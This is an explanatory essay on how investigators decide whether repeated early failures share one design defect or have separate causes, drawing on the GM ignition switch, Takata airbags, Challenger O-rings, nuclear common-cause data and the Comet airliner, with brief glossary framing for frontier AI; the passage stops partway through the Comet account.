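# Shared design defect or separate faults: how investigators read early failures in engineered systems and in frontier AI

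## The decision investigators face when early failures repeat

When a new product fails two or three times early in its service life, investigators have to decide how far the problem extends. The failures often look different. One car may stall on a motorway, for example, while another's airbag fails to inflate in a crash. The manufacturer or regulator must then choose whether to repair each fault as it appears, change the design, or take every copy of the product out of use until the cause is clear. The right choice depends largely on whether the failures share one hidden cause or have separate causes. Makers of aircraft, medical equipment and cars have faced this problem many times. Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day) now face it too, when several of their systems misbehave within a few months.

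### A switch, a stall and an airbag

The General Motors (GM) ignition-switch case illustrates most of this vocabulary. Valukas (2014), the lawyer GM asked to reconstruct the events, told a US Senate subcommittee in *Testimony of Anton R. Valukas* that a single engineer had approved a switch far below the company's own specification for the Cobalt and other cars. The key could slip too easily into the Accessory position, which shut off the engine while the car was moving and left the driver without power steering or power brakes. GM's engineers knew about the stalls but did not consider them a safety matter. Those who investigated the Cobalt in 2004 and 2005 did not understand that a key in Accessory also disabled the airbags. From 2007, GM staff noticed that airbags were failing to deploy, but for years they did not connect this to the switch, although people outside the company had done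 so as early as 2007.

An *anomaly* is any behaviour of a system outside what its designers expected, whether or not it does harm. An *incident* is an anomaly that did harm or came close to it. The *proximate cause* of a failure is the last event or condition that directly produced it. For the airbag that stayed folded, this was a key in the wrong position. The *root cause* is the condition whose removal would have prevented the failure and others like it, in this case the weak switch. The switch caused both the stalls and the dead airbags, so it was also a *shared cause* (also called a common cause), one underlying condition that produces several seemingly separate failures. It was a *latent defect* too, meaning a flaw of design or manufacture that is present from the start but shows only under certain conditions. An *isolated fault* is one whose repair leaves the chance of the other observed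 failures unchanged. A broken window winder in the same Cobalt would have been an isolated fault.

One remedy is a *patch*, which removes one observed way of failing and leaves the design as it is. In February 2005, for example, GM drafted a notice advising customers to take unessential items off their key chains. The following month its engineers presented two "Best Solutions", neither of which improved the switch, according to pages of Valukas's full report that the Center for Auto Safety (2016) published. A *redesign* changes the design, or the process that makes the product, to remove a whole class of failures. GM did something close to this in 2006, when the engineer who had approved the weak switch authorised a stiffer one. Cars already on the road still had the weak switch, so they needed *fleet action*, which means grounding, recalling, pausing or modifying every copy of a product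 because some have failed. *Containment* limits the harm of a failure without removing its cause, as a sprinkler does in a burning building.

A group of failures passes the *same-fix test* if one concrete change would have prevented all of them. In hindsight the Cobalt passes easily, because a switch that met GM's specification would have prevented the stalls and the airbag failures that followed from them. At the time, the stalls looked like a convenience problem and the airbag failures looked like a problem with the airbags.

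In AI, the system that fails is a *model*, a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data rather than from rules a programmer wrote. Training adjusts numbers called *weights*, which are identical in every copy of a given version. An *agent* is a model that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or a command line. Developers put models through *evaluations*, structured tests of what they can do or tend to do, often inside a *sandbox*, a closed computing environment meant to keep a model's actions from affecting real systems. Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a *chain of thought*, before they act. Investigators use it as evidence, though it may not accurately show what drove the behaviour.

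*Reinforcement learning* trains a model by strengthening behaviour that earns a score called the reward. *Reward hacking* means earning the reward without doing the task as the designers intended. *Misalignment* is a broader term for a model pursuing goals, or using methods, that its developers and users did not want.

### Design defects and manufacturing defects

Once investigators suspect a shared cause, they have to work out which copies of the product have it. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American liability law reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, defines a manufacturing defect as a departure from the product's intended design, however careful the maker was. Such a defect therefore affects some batches, and a manufacturer with good records can recall those and leave the rest alone. A design defect affects every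 copy, because the fault is in the intended design itself.

Takata's airbag inflators show how much can depend on telling a shared defect from separate faults. An inflator is a metal canister in which a propellant burns to fill the bag, and some of Takata's burst and threw shrapnel at the people in the car. The table lists the suspected cause and the size of the US recalls at selected points in time. Its figures up to 2014 come from the *Takata Recall List* (2014), and the later ones come from the *Fact Sheet* (2016) on the history of the recalls by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of car safety.

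| Date | Suspected cause | Size of the action |
|---|---|---|
| November 2008 | Badly made propellant from one plant | 3,940 cars |
| June 2009 | The same, over a wider range of cars | 440,000 cars |
| April and May 2013 | Poor pressing, and possible moisture during production | About 1.9 million cars |
| June to October 2014 | Long exposure to humid climates | About 4.3 million cars, in humid regions |
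| May 2015 | A possible defect in some inflators, on the basis of test results | About 22 million inflators |
| May 2016 | Propellant that degrades with age, moisture and heat | A further 35 to 40 million inflators |

For the first five years, the recalls were for manufacturing defects, and each covered only the suspect batches. NHTSA's *Fact Sheet* (2016) on that year's expansion gives the regulator's conclusion that the propellant, ammonium nitrate without a drying agent, degrades over time "even in the absence of manufacturing defects". Even a perfectly made inflator would become dangerous after an estimated six to nine years in the hottest and most humid states and 15 to 20 in the mildest. From then on, batch numbers affected only the order in which inflators were recalled.

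The manufacturing explanation was partly right, though. NHTSA later traced nine of the 11 US deaths it had counted by then to inflators in certain 2001 to 2003 Honda and Acura cars. Those model years fall within the range that Honda had recalled for badly made propellant. A manufacturing defect probably made some inflators fail early and so hid the slower design defect in all the others.

US aviation law requires the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) to answer the same question. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Part 39—Airworthiness Directives* (2002), the FAA issues a binding order on an aircraft type when it finds an unsafe condition in one product and judges that condition likely to "exist or develop" in others of the same type design. Because the condition need only be likely to develop, an order can cover aircraft that are still sound.

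### The level at which failures are shared

The Takata case also shows why investigators can correctly attribute failures to either one cause or several. By early 2013 the company had traced its passenger-side ruptures to two lapses, according to the chronology *Takata Airbag Inflator Ruptures* (2014). Workers at Moses Lake, Washington, had misused a machine feature meant to reject poorly pressed propellant wafers, and the plant at Monclova, Mexico, had stored wafers where moisture could reach them. These were separate production faults, and fixing one would not fix the other. They were closely related in design, however, because both did their damage through a propellant that tolerates moisture badly and had nothing to keep it dry.

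A shared cause can be in a single part, as at GM, or in the design or a production process. It can also be in the inspection or test equipment, which lets unrelated faults through together when it fails. At Moses Lake, the reject feature failed and let through any wafer with too little compression. The cause can also be in the organisation. In June 2014 Takata found that the production records it had used to decide which cars to recall might have been inadequate or incomplete, so several manufacturers had to widen their recalls. Valukas found failures throughout GM, from individual errors to a committee structure he called byzantine.

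In training slides on mishap investigation, NASA warns against stopping at the part that broke, because the underlying causes may go on producing similar mishaps in the same or related areas. The advice is sound, but each higher level of cause covers more failures and gives the engineer less that is specific to change. An engineer can act on "press the wafers harder" more easily than on "improve the safety culture". A claim that failures share a cause therefore means little until the investigator specifies the level of that cause and what the repair would be.

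### Two ways to be wrong

Investigators can err by patching faults one by one when they share a design defect, or by stopping or redesigning a whole fleet when the faults are unrelated.

GM made the first error. Michigan Public (2014) reported that the company took more than a decade to disclose the switch failures, recalled 2.6 million cars and attributed 13 deaths to the switch. Patching under a wrong diagnosis can also obscure the evidence. The engineer who strengthened the GM switch in 2006 kept the old part number, so investigators spent years trying to work out why accident data differed so sharply before and after model year 2008 when the switch was supposedly the same. An outside expert working for a plaintiff's lawyer finally took the switches apart and compared them. In Takata's case, many repairs replaced an old inflator with a new one of the same design, and the 2016 recall expansion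 had to include those replacements too.

The second error usually kills fewer people and is harder to see afterwards, because nobody holds an inquiry into a recall that was too large. But owners still lose the use of the product, and spare parts and engineers go to sound copies while faulty ones wait. In a small example from April 2011, Honda recalled 896,000 cars worldwide to find about 2,430 defective replacement inflators, roughly one for every 370 cars. A redesign can also introduce new faults. Cook's *How Complex Systems Fail* argues that remedies adopted after an accident usually make a system more complex and more tightly coupled, which adds places for the next failure to start. A team that has blamed everything on one defect may also stop looking for others.

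The decision to stop a fleet depends on how much harm each error would do, as well as on how likely the defect is to be shared. Let *p* be the probability that the defect is shared, *H* the harm from patching if it is, and *C* the harm from stopping the fleet if it is not. Stopping has the lower expected harm when *pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*, that is, when *p* > *C*/(*C* + *H*). If missing a shared defect would do nineteen times as much harm as a needless stop, stopping is justified once the probability of a shared defect exceeds five per cent. In practice, nobody knows *H* in advance, and there are intermediate measures such as a regional recall or a temporary restriction. But the formula explains how a regulator can ground a fleet while believing that the failures are probably unrelated.

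### Why the decision comes before the proof

Early in a product's life, few copies are in service, those copies are young, and the conditions that expose a latent defect may be rare. Takata's first known rupture came in May 2004. The company received photographs of it a year later, judged from them that it was a one-off anomaly, and ran no physical tests on inflators at that time. After three more reports arrived in 2007, Takata tested about 42 inflators from cars in the field and found nothing wrong. This was weak evidence of safety, because if one inflator in a hundred were ready to burst, a test of 42 would still show no rupture about two times in three. Investigators can learn more from limited data with other statistical and physical tests, but they cannot observe in year three a defect that takes ten years to appear.

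In practice, waiting for more data means waiting for more accidents. NHTSA did not wait for the full research on the Takata inflators. In a statement from the U.S. Department of Transportation (2016), its administrator claimed that the agency's actions in 2015 had put the recall a year ahead of where it would otherwise have been. The agency was judging its own decision, so the estimate should be discounted somewhat. Its treatment of the inflators that contained a drying agent is a more interesting precedent. Nobody had reported one rupturing from degraded propellant, but NHTSA still gave Takata until the end of 2019 to show that they were safe or recall them too. An order like this decides in advance that the manufacturer will bear the cost if the evidence stays thin.

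### The objection that accidents have no root cause

One school of thought in safety science holds that the search for a root cause is misconceived. Cook, a physician writing about patient safety, argues that complex systems have so many layers of defence that an accident requires several faults at once, each insufficient by itself. Singling one out as "the" cause therefore reflects, in Cook's view, a social need for something to blame. Kitchen Soap's *each necessary but only jointly sufficient* (2012) takes the same view. Surfing Complexity's *Not causal chains, but interactions and adaptations* (2025) extends the criticism to careful root cause analysis. It examines a guide from Britain's Health and Safety Executive that a defender of the method had recommended as a good one, and still concludes that the method rests on a wrong model of how complex systems fail.

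In the Takata airbag case, investigators used "root cause" for a combination of factors. David Kelly, who ran the tests for a group of car makers, said that an inflator was at risk only when poor design, the missing drying agent and a hot climate with wide temperature swings were all present. He called this combination "the root cause", according to IndustryWeek's *Takata Airbag Failures Caused by Design, Chemistry, Climate*. Takata's technical report (2016) also gives one root cause and then lists several elements within it, including moisture slowly entering the inflator over about a decade.

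But if each condition is necessary, removing any one of them would have prevented the accident, which is all that the same-fix test requires. A manufacturer can put a drying agent in a canister, for example, even though nobody can make Florida's air less humid. Investigators can therefore ask which necessary conditions the failures share, and which of those someone can change, without assuming that there is a single true cause.

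Cook also argues that an identical accident is already very unlikely because the mix of hidden faults in a system keeps changing. This seems right for a hospital ward, where staff, patients and equipment change from week to week. It is much less convincing for mass-produced goods, where millions of copies have the same flaw for years and the same accident does happen again. The objection is strongest when the failures share only a vague condition such as poor management. An investigator who names that condition as the shared cause can blame someone but still can't propose a repair.

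## Tests that separate a shared cause from separate faults

Investigators usually begin by counting failures, since a count needs no theory about what went wrong. They then look for patterns in which copies of the product failed, take the parts apart, try to make sound ones fail, and ask whether one repair would cover every case. No single step is enough to show whether the failures share a cause. Investigators can go badly wrong if they treat how often a product fails as an explanation of why it fails.

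### Comparing the count with the claimed rate

Suppose a manufacturer claims that a part fails once in a million hours of use, and the fleet then has three failures in its first 100,000 hours. The expected number of failures, *μ*, is the rate multiplied by the hours, or 0.1. If failures happen independently and at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, in which the probability of exactly *n* failures is exp(−*μ*) × *μ*ⁿ / *n*!. The investigator wants the probability of a result at least this bad, so she adds up the chances of zero, one and two failures and subtracts the total from one:

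P(3 or more) = 1 − exp(−0.1) × (1 + 0.1 + 0.005) ≈ 0.00015

That is about one chance in 6,500. Investigators of the Boeing 787 battery fires had to make a similar comparison in 2013, and it also cast doubt on the claimed rate.

The test refutes the claimed rate but doesn't show why it is wrong. Every copy may have the same weak seal, five unrelated parts may each be somewhat worse than the maker thought, or the maker's analysts may have overlooked one way of failing. Any of these could produce the same three failures. The test also gives only a rough estimate of the true rate. Three failures in 100,000 hours are compatible, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, with anything from about 6 to 88 failures per million hours.

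The calculation also needs an accurate count of hours of use, starting from the day the first copy entered service. An investigator who starts counting at the first failure leaves out the failure-free hours before it, which makes the product look less reliable than it is.

### Weighing a shared defect against the alternatives

Bayes' theorem lets investigators combine the count with what they believed beforehand. They start with prior odds for a defect and multiply them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the observed failures are with the defect than without it. The result is the posterior odds. Take a prior probability of 5 per cent, or odds of 1 to 19. If the defect multiplies the failure rate by *m*, the likelihood ratio for three failures in the example above is

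*m*³ × exp(−0.1 × (*m* − 1))

The investigator still has to choose *m*, and the answer depends heavily on the choice.

| The defect multiplies the rate by | Expected failures | Chance of exactly three | Posterior probability of the defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 1.3% | 82% |
| 30 | 3 | 22% | 99% |
| 100 | 10 | 0.8% | 73% |
| 300 | 30 | Less than one in a billion | Practically zero |

If the defect raises the failure rate 30-fold, the investigator expects three failures, the number that occurred. With a 100-fold increase she expects ten, so seeing only three lowers the posterior to about 73 per cent. With a 300-fold increase, three failures are overwhelming evidence against the defect. An engineer who considers only a catastrophic flaw may therefore dismiss a real but moderate one. The usual remedy is to spread the prior over several severities. Spreading it evenly over the four in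 the table gives a posterior of about 96 per cent.

A more serious problem is that this calculation allows only two possibilities, that the claimed rate is right or that a shared defect exists. Suppose the investigator adds a third, that several separate faults together raise the rate 30-fold. She gives it a prior of 20 per cent, leaving 5 per cent for a shared defect that raises the rate by the same amount and 75 per cent for the claimed rate. After three failures, the probability of the claimed rate falls to about 0.2 per cent, while that of a shared defect rises to 20 per cent and that of separate faults to 80 per cent. The last two probabilities have grown by the same factor, so the odds between them are still one to four. Counting further failures would not change those odds.

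### Patterns by batch and by age

To tell the two explanations apart, investigators need a feature of the failures that would be likely if they shared a cause but unlikely if the faults were separate. The production batch is often the easiest to check. If a fleet consists of ten equal batches and the failures are unrelated, the chance that all three come from the same batch is one in 100. A bad batch would make that result nearly certain. The likelihood ratio is therefore about 100, which raises the odds of a shared defect from the one to four given above to about 25 to one, a probability of roughly 96 per cent.

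Comparing failures across production batches works only for manufacturing defects, since failures from a design defect should appear evenly across the batches. To find a design defect, an investigator has to group the failures by a factor that can trigger it, such as temperature, hours of use, or how owners handle the product.

For age, engineers commonly use the Weibull distribution. They fit it to the ages at which copies failed and the ages that the surviving copies have reached. It gives the hazard, meaning the failure rate at age *t* among copies that are still working, as

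*h*(*t*) = (*k*/*η*) × (*t*/*η*)^(*k* − 1)

Here *η* sets the time scale and *k* is the shape parameter. When *k* is below 1, the hazard falls with age, as typically happens when weak copies fail early and leave the sound ones behind. When *k* equals 1, the hazard is constant, as the Poisson test assumes. When *k* is above 1, the hazard rises with age, as it does with wear, metal fatigue or slow chemical decay. With *k* = 3, for example, doubling the age quadruples the hazard.

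The estimate of *k* is usually poor early in a product's life. If an engineer estimates *k* at 1.5 from three failure ages, the standard large-sample approximation puts the true value anywhere from about 0.6 to 3.6, so she can't tell early-life failures from wear. That range understates the uncertainty in a sample this small. Even a large sample can mislead if it mixes different kinds of failure. A single curve fitted to both Takata's badly pressed inflators and its slowly decaying ones, for example, would describe neither group. A high *k* also doesn't establish a shared cause, because it shows only that failures become more likely with age, and two unrelated parts can both wear out.

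### The flights missing from the O-ring plot

Grouping also fails if investigators look only at the copies that went wrong. The best-known example is from the night before the Space Shuttle Challenger broke up in January 1986. The statisticians Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley reanalysed the case in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989). Cherry reprinted the paper's introduction in *'Challenger'*, a handout for statistics students at the University of Waterloo.

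O-rings are the rubber seals in the joints of the shuttle's booster rockets. The forecast for launch was 31°F, just below freezing, and engineers and managers from NASA and Morton Thiokol, which made the rocket motors, spent three hours discussing whether cold would harm the seals. They had a plot of the seven earlier flights on which O-rings had heat damage. The coldest flight, at 53°F, had three damaged rings, but one of the warmest, at 75°F, had two, and the flights between them had one each. The points made a rough U, and the participants concluded that the flight history held no evidence of a temperature effect.

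They had left out the 16 flights without damage, all launched at 66°F or warmer, because they thought those flights carried no information about temperature. The full record shows damage on all four launches below 66°F and on three of the 19 warmer launches. If temperature made no difference, the chance that the seven damaged flights would include all four of the coldest is about 0.4 per cent. That figure slightly overstates the evidence, because it uses a dividing line chosen after seeing the data. Dalal and his colleagues avoided this problem by using logistic regression, which fits a smooth curve for the probability of damage at each temperature, and still found strong evidence of an effect. They estimated the probability of a catastrophic joint failure to be at least 13 per cent at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent if NASA had waited for 60°F. The 13 per cent estimate assumes that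 the curve holds at temperatures well below those of earlier launches, since no shuttle had launched within 22 degrees of 31°F.

Cherry asks whether people would have read the plot correctly, even without the missing flights, if one ring had been damaged on the 75°F flight instead of two. They quite possibly would have, since most of the right-hand side of the U depended on that one extra ring.

Some participants argued from the physical evidence that temperature mattered. In its fax to NASA, Thiokol called the temperature data inconclusive but also noted that colder O-rings would be harder and take longer to seat. So the engineers already had a plausible mechanism that would act on every seal in the rocket at once.

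### When redundant parts fail together

Each of those joints had two O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. Designers often provide duplicates, and the calculated chance of losing both is very low if they fail independently. Suppose a system has two channels, each a complete set of equipment that can do the job alone. If each channel fails with probability 0.001 when the operator needs it, and the failures are independent, both fail with probability 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. Cold air that stiffens both O-rings makes their failures dependent, so the probabilities can't be multiplied this way.

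The simplest correction is the beta-factor model. Let *Q* be the total probability that one channel fails, and let *β* be the fraction of *Q* that comes from causes which disable both channels. Each channel then fails from a shared cause with probability *βQ* and from its own causes with probability (1 − *β*)*Q*. Both channels are lost if the shared cause occurs or if each fails separately, so

P(both fail) ≈ *βQ* + ((1 − *β*)*Q*)²

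With *Q* = 0.001 and *β* = 0.1, the shared term is 0.0001 and the separate term is less than 0.000001. Joint failure is therefore about a hundred times more likely than it would be if the channels failed independently. Adding a third identical channel hardly helps, because the shared term stays at 0.0001 however many channels there are.

An investigator who finds both channels dead at the same moment can also use the model in reverse, because the ratio of its two terms gives the odds of a shared cause against a coincidence. Here a shared cause accounts for 99 per cent of such events, and it would still account for about 91 per cent if *β* were only 0.01. Simultaneous failure of redundant parts is therefore much stronger evidence of a shared cause than two failures in different aircraft in different months. If she finds one channel dead and doesn't yet know why, the chance that the other is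 dead too is about *β*, or one in ten, compared with the usual one in a thousand.

In the beta-factor model, the user assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, a help page from a maker of reliability software. This assumption is crude, because real shared causes often disable only some of the components. Analysts with enough data prefer the alpha-factor model, in which they estimate separately the fraction of failure events that disable one component, two components, three, and so on.

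### How nuclear regulators classify events

Nuclear regulators have put more effort into estimating *β* than almost anyone. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) starts with groups of components that analysts think have a high potential to fail from the same cause. The components in a group are usually similar in mission, manufacturer, maintenance or environment. A typical group would be the four identical pumps of one cooling system.

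NRC guidance defines a common-cause event as a dependent failure in which two or more components are in a failed state at the same time, or within a short interval, as the direct result of a shared cause. The Nuclear Energy Agency's *International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE)* (2012), the coding manual for a database that several countries share, uses a broader definition. It includes components that are only impaired and allows a longer interval of two inspection periods, because a standby pump that breaks in March may go unnoticed until it is tested in April.

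For each event the coder works through a form:

1. She records how many components the cause could have reached, including any that it left unharmed.
2. She gives the date on which staff found each fault and, if possible, estimates how long it had been there.
3. She grades every exposed component as completely failed, degraded, incipient (working, but with a flaw that would get worse) or working. The NRC's numerical equivalents are 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.
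4. She picks a root cause from a list that includes design or manufacture, environmental stress, human action and wear. Where the report gives both an immediate and an underlying cause, she picks the one the components have in common.
5. She records what links the components, how confident she is that they share a cause, how close together they failed and what the plant did about it.

Analysts then turn the grades into weights. If one pump won't start and its twin is running hot, the pair counts as half a joint failure. If the coder is only half confident that the two faults share a cause, the pair counts as a quarter. Weighting doubtful cases seems sensible, because a yes-or-no database would have to drop them or count them in full. But the weights are less precise than they look. The manual says that coders' reasons for classifying an event as common-cause are subjective, and it tells them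 to enter a complete failure when the description is vague.

Chatri, Azhar and colleagues (2026), in *The International Common Cause Failure Data Exchange (ICDE) Project*, report that the database now holds 2,197 events from about 209,000 group-years of operation (a group-year is one set of similar components watched for one year). That is roughly one event per group per century, so no single country could learn much from its own plants. Every component in the group failed completely in only 173 of the events, or 8 per cent. In another 267, at least two components failed completely, but not all. An analyst who assumed that every event disabled the whole group, as the beta-factor model does, would therefore overstate the severity of most events, although many of the milder ones might have become complete failures if nobody had found them.

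Digital control equipment looks different, with complete failures in five of ten events. Redundant digital channels often run the same software, so a high proportion of complete failures would not be surprising. But ten events are too few to estimate a rate, and the project's members say they will focus on qualitative lessons for now.

The most common cause of complete failures in the database is human action in design or operation, not faulty manufacture. Chatri and colleagues point out that staff use the same procedure on every component in a group, and often the same people do the work, so a mistake in the procedure affects all the backups. They suggest using different staff for different components. An engineer who compared only the hardware would miss this kind of shared cause, because the pumps might have no fault until someone serviced them.

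Regulators also consider shared causes when they find only a single fault. When inspectors find that a plant's poor work has affected one component, NRC analysts raise both the failure probability of that component and the probability of a common-cause failure across its redundant partners. In the agency's experience, the second adjustment often adds substantially to the assessed risk.

### Examining the parts and making them fail

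Investigators can use statistics to decide where to look, but they eventually have to examine the failed parts. Physical examination can show whether two parts failed in the same way, such as from a crack that started at the same hole. It works best when investigators also examine sound parts, for the same reason that the undamaged shuttle flights mattered. If half of the sound parts have the same crack, the crack alone can't explain the failures.

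The main limit of comparing damage is that different faults can leave similar damage. Two burnt-out electrical boxes look much the same whether the fire started in a capacitor or a loose connector, and the fire may have destroyed the one part that would show the difference. Similar damage shows only that the failures ended the same way, so the investigator still has to trace each one back until they lead to a common cause or to clearly separate ones.

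Reproducing a failure tests whether the suspected mechanism can cause it at all. British investigators did this for the Comet airliner by repeatedly pressurising a fuselage in a water tank until it burst. In a good reproduction, the investigator can also turn the failure on and off by changing one condition. She can then check the result against details of the real accident that she did not use to form the theory, such as where the first tear began. Even so, she has shown only that the mechanism is sufficient to cause the failure, and another mechanism might have caused the second accident.

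Failing to reproduce a fault is much weaker evidence, particularly when the fault is rare. A laboratory needs about 3,000 trials to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand failure at least once, and the trials have to include whatever condition triggers it.

### Applying the same-fix test

The same-fix test draws on counts, patterns and laboratory work. Suppose one pump leaks in March, another of the same model overheats in May, and a third trips its circuit breaker in June. An engineer suspects an undersized bearing. She should first write down the proposed change in enough detail for a workshop to make it, such as a bearing of a stated larger size. Then she asks, for each failure separately, whether it would still have happened with the new bearing.

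In March, the shaft wobbled and wore away the seal, so a larger bearing would have prevented the leak. In May, the bearing overheated, so a larger one would have prevented that failure too. But in June, according to the records, the electrical load was normal and a contact in the breaker had corroded, so a larger bearing would have made no difference. The engineer now has a shared cause for the first two failures and an isolated fault for the third. She should not stretch the theory to cover all three, even though a single explanation would sound more impressive in a report.

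Some proposed changes seem to pass the test without identifying a shared cause. More testing before sale would have prevented almost any failure, but a workshop can't tell from that what to change. The same is true of no longer using the pump, and a proposed change must leave the product able to do its job. A containment measure, such as a steel box, can also look like a common fix because it might keep all three pumps from hurting anyone, but they would still fail. Several changes may pass, such as a drying agent or another propellant in the Takata inflators, so the test doesn't determine which change is best.

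Before anyone makes the change, investigators can only argue about what effect it would have had. Afterwards, they can check the prediction that the failures in the group will decline together while the isolated faults continue as before. This takes longer than people expect. At the original rate of three failures per 100,000 hours, even if the repair does nothing, the fleet has a 55 per cent chance of running for 20,000 hours without a failure and about a 5 per cent chance of running for 100,000 hours without one.

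### Clusters, publicity and repairs

Random failures cluster more than most people expect. If a fleet has unrelated failures at an average of one a month, there is about a 63 per cent chance that at least one calendar month in the year will have three or more. An investigator will then look for what the three have in common. If she tries 20 independent groupings, such as supplier, region, shift or software version, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking significant by accident, she has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one false pattern. Regulators face the same problem across products. A regulator who watched a thousand fleets like the one in the first example, all with correct claimed rates, would still have about a 14 per cent chance of seeing a one-in-6,500 result in at least one of them.

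The best protection against mistaking a coincidence for a shared cause is to form a theory from the first failures and test it on later ones. But a regulator who thinks people may die can't always wait for more failures. She can instead demand stronger evidence the more groupings her staff tried, or ask for a physical mechanism that would explain the pattern. Developers who use software to group AI failures have to guard against the same mistake, since a program can try thousands of groupings in an afternoon.

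Publicity can also raise the number of reported failures without any change in the number of actual failures. If owners report a tenth of stalls before a news story and half of them afterwards, reports rise fivefold even though the cars stall as often as before. Owners also learn from the story what to look for, so their descriptions become more alike, which can make separate faults look like one defect. Investigators can partly correct for this by sorting failures by the date they happened rather than the date they were reported, and by relying on records that publicity affects less, such as deaths or warranty repairs from before the story. They can also check whether complaints about unrelated parts of the same product rose at the same time.

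Professional reporting has a milder version of the problem. Chatri and colleagues warn that a minor impairment may be reportable in one country but not in another, so a difference between two national rates may come from the reporting rules. Test schedules can also make separate faults look simultaneous. Technicians who check four pumps on the same day may find four faults that arose weeks apart. The Nuclear Energy Agency therefore asks coders to record whether the plant staggers its tests and to estimate how long each fault was present before anyone found it.

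Repairs change the data too. A manufacturer who replaces suspect parts removes the copies most likely to fail next and resets the part's age, so an analyst who uses the car's age will get the wrong Weibull shape. In the nuclear database, if a plant replaces parts on sound components because a parallel one failed, coders grade the sound components as incipient failures. This caution is reasonable, but it makes the record look more like a shared cause when a plant replaces parts widely after one fault. Managers also tend to order repairs after an unusually bad run, when failures would probably have returned to their usual rate anyway. In an extreme case, GM's part number stayed the same after a repair, so investigators did not know the repair had taken place. Investigators can interpret a fall in failures only if somebody has recorded which copies were repaired and when, and it helps a great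 deal if a few of the old parts have been kept.

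## The Comet airliner, 1953 to 1955

The de Havilland Comet was the first jet airliner to carry passengers on scheduled flights. It entered service with British Overseas Airways Corporation (BOAC) on 2 May 1952 and cruised at 35,000 feet or more, about twice as high as other airliners of the time. At full height, the pressure in the cabin was 8.25 pounds per square inch (psi) higher than outside, a difference about 50 percent greater than was usual. The cabin therefore stretched slightly on every climb and relaxed on every descent. Within two years three Comets broke up in flight, and the experts gave a different explanation each time. The fullest account is the Ministry of Transport and Civil Aviation's *Civil Aircraft Accident* (1955), the report of a public Court of Inquiry under Lord Cohen.

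### A storm near Calcutta

On 2 May 1953 a Comet climbing out of Calcutta flew into a severe thunderstorm and broke up about six minutes after take-off, killing all 43 people on board. Just over three weeks later, an Indian court reported that the storm had overstressed the airframe, either through gusts or because the pilot moved the controls too hard. The court also asked for a closer study of the wreckage to find which part had failed first, according to the FAA's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*.

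The storm is still the official cause, and Cohen's court saw no sufficient reason to doubt it. The FAA nevertheless treats the Calcutta accident as the first of three structural break-ups. Some physical evidence counts against a cabin burst like the later ones, because the aircraft was still below 7,500 feet, where even sea-level pressure in the cabin would have produced a difference of only about 3.6 psi. But a storm strong enough to break a sound aircraft would also break a weakened one, so nobody can confidently say whether Calcutta belongs in the series.

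### The suspects after Elba

On 10 January 1954 the Comet G-ALYP, known as Yoke Peter, left Rome for London in good weather. About 20 minutes later, near 27,000 feet, a radio message from the crew stopped in mid-sentence. The aircraft fell into the sea off Elba and all 35 people on board died. BOAC suspended its Comet passenger services at once, but the government left the Comet's certificate of airworthiness in force.

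A committee under Charles Abell, a senior BOAC engineer, then considered what modifications the fleet needed before it could fly again. Its members came from the airline, de Havilland and the Air Registration Board, the body that advised on certifying British civil aircraft. With almost no wreckage to examine, they listed everything that might have destroyed the aircraft and worked through the list.

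| Suspected cause | What the committee had in mind | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Flutter | Dangerous vibration of a control surface after a linkage failed or worked loose | Special inspection of the linkages and control surfaces |
| Structural failure | Abnormally high loads from gusts | Survey of all parts that earlier experience made suspect |
| Flying controls | Faults in the hydraulic units or their connections | Examination of possible faults, and special investigations |
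| Fatigue | Mainly the wing, because a prototype's had cracked after the equivalent of 6,700 flying hours | One modification and two special inspections, for the wing |
| Bursting of the cabin | Defective window panels, or damage from loading steps | Review of damage, repairs and possible panel defects |
| Engines | Fire | Changes to remove every fire risk the members could imagine |

*Fatigue* is the weakening of metal by a load applied and removed many times, even if the metal could carry the same load steadily without harm. The committee thought it more likely in the wing than in the cabin, because gusts load a wing far more often than flights pressurise a cabin. A De Havilland test also seemed to rule out fatigue in the cabin, since a cabin section had survived about 18,000 pressurisations, far more than any Comet had undergone in flight.

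When the work ended, the committee still considered fire the most likely cause. It had arranged for steel plate to be fitted around parts of the engines in case a turbine blade broke off, although the engine's makers had no record of that happening.

BOAC told the minister in February that, unless a new clue emerged, it would soon have taken all possible steps. The Air Registration Board's chairman, Lord Brabazon, conceded that no definite cause was known but wrote that the modifications covered "every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory body, the Air Safety Board, warned that some other cause might be "common to both disasters" (Elba and Calcutta). It still recommended returning the Comet to normal service once the modifications were complete and flight-tested. The minister agreed, and Comet passenger flights resumed on 23 March 1954.

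Yoke Peter's engines had reached their manufacturer two days earlier, so the modifications meant to prevent an engine failure were in place before anyone had examined the engines.

### The second loss, near Naples

On 8 April, 16 days after services resumed, the Comet G-ALYY, or Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples on its way from Rome to Cairo. It was flying under charter to South African Airways, and all 21 people on board died. The wreckage sank in more than 3,000 feet of water, too deep for salvage. BOAC stopped flying its Comets again, and this time the government withdrew the Comet's airworthiness certificate.

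Yoke Peter had been flying for about 20 minutes and Yoke Yoke for about 38, although Cohen's court wrote that both accidents happened at about the same height and about the same time after take-off. A more useful similarity is that both aircraft were near the top of the climb, when the pressure on the cabin wall would have been high.

Yoke Yoke had also been through the modification programme, so its loss, which killed 21 people, was evidence against every cause that the modifications had addressed. Mainly for these two reasons, engineers at the Royal Aircraft Establishment (RAE), the government research centre at Farnborough, began to suspect cabin fatigue.

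### The water tank at Farnborough

The government gave the whole problem to the RAE's director, Sir Arnold Hall. On 18 April he decided to pressurise a complete Comet cabin repeatedly until it failed or proved sound. He regarded this as one line of inquiry among several.

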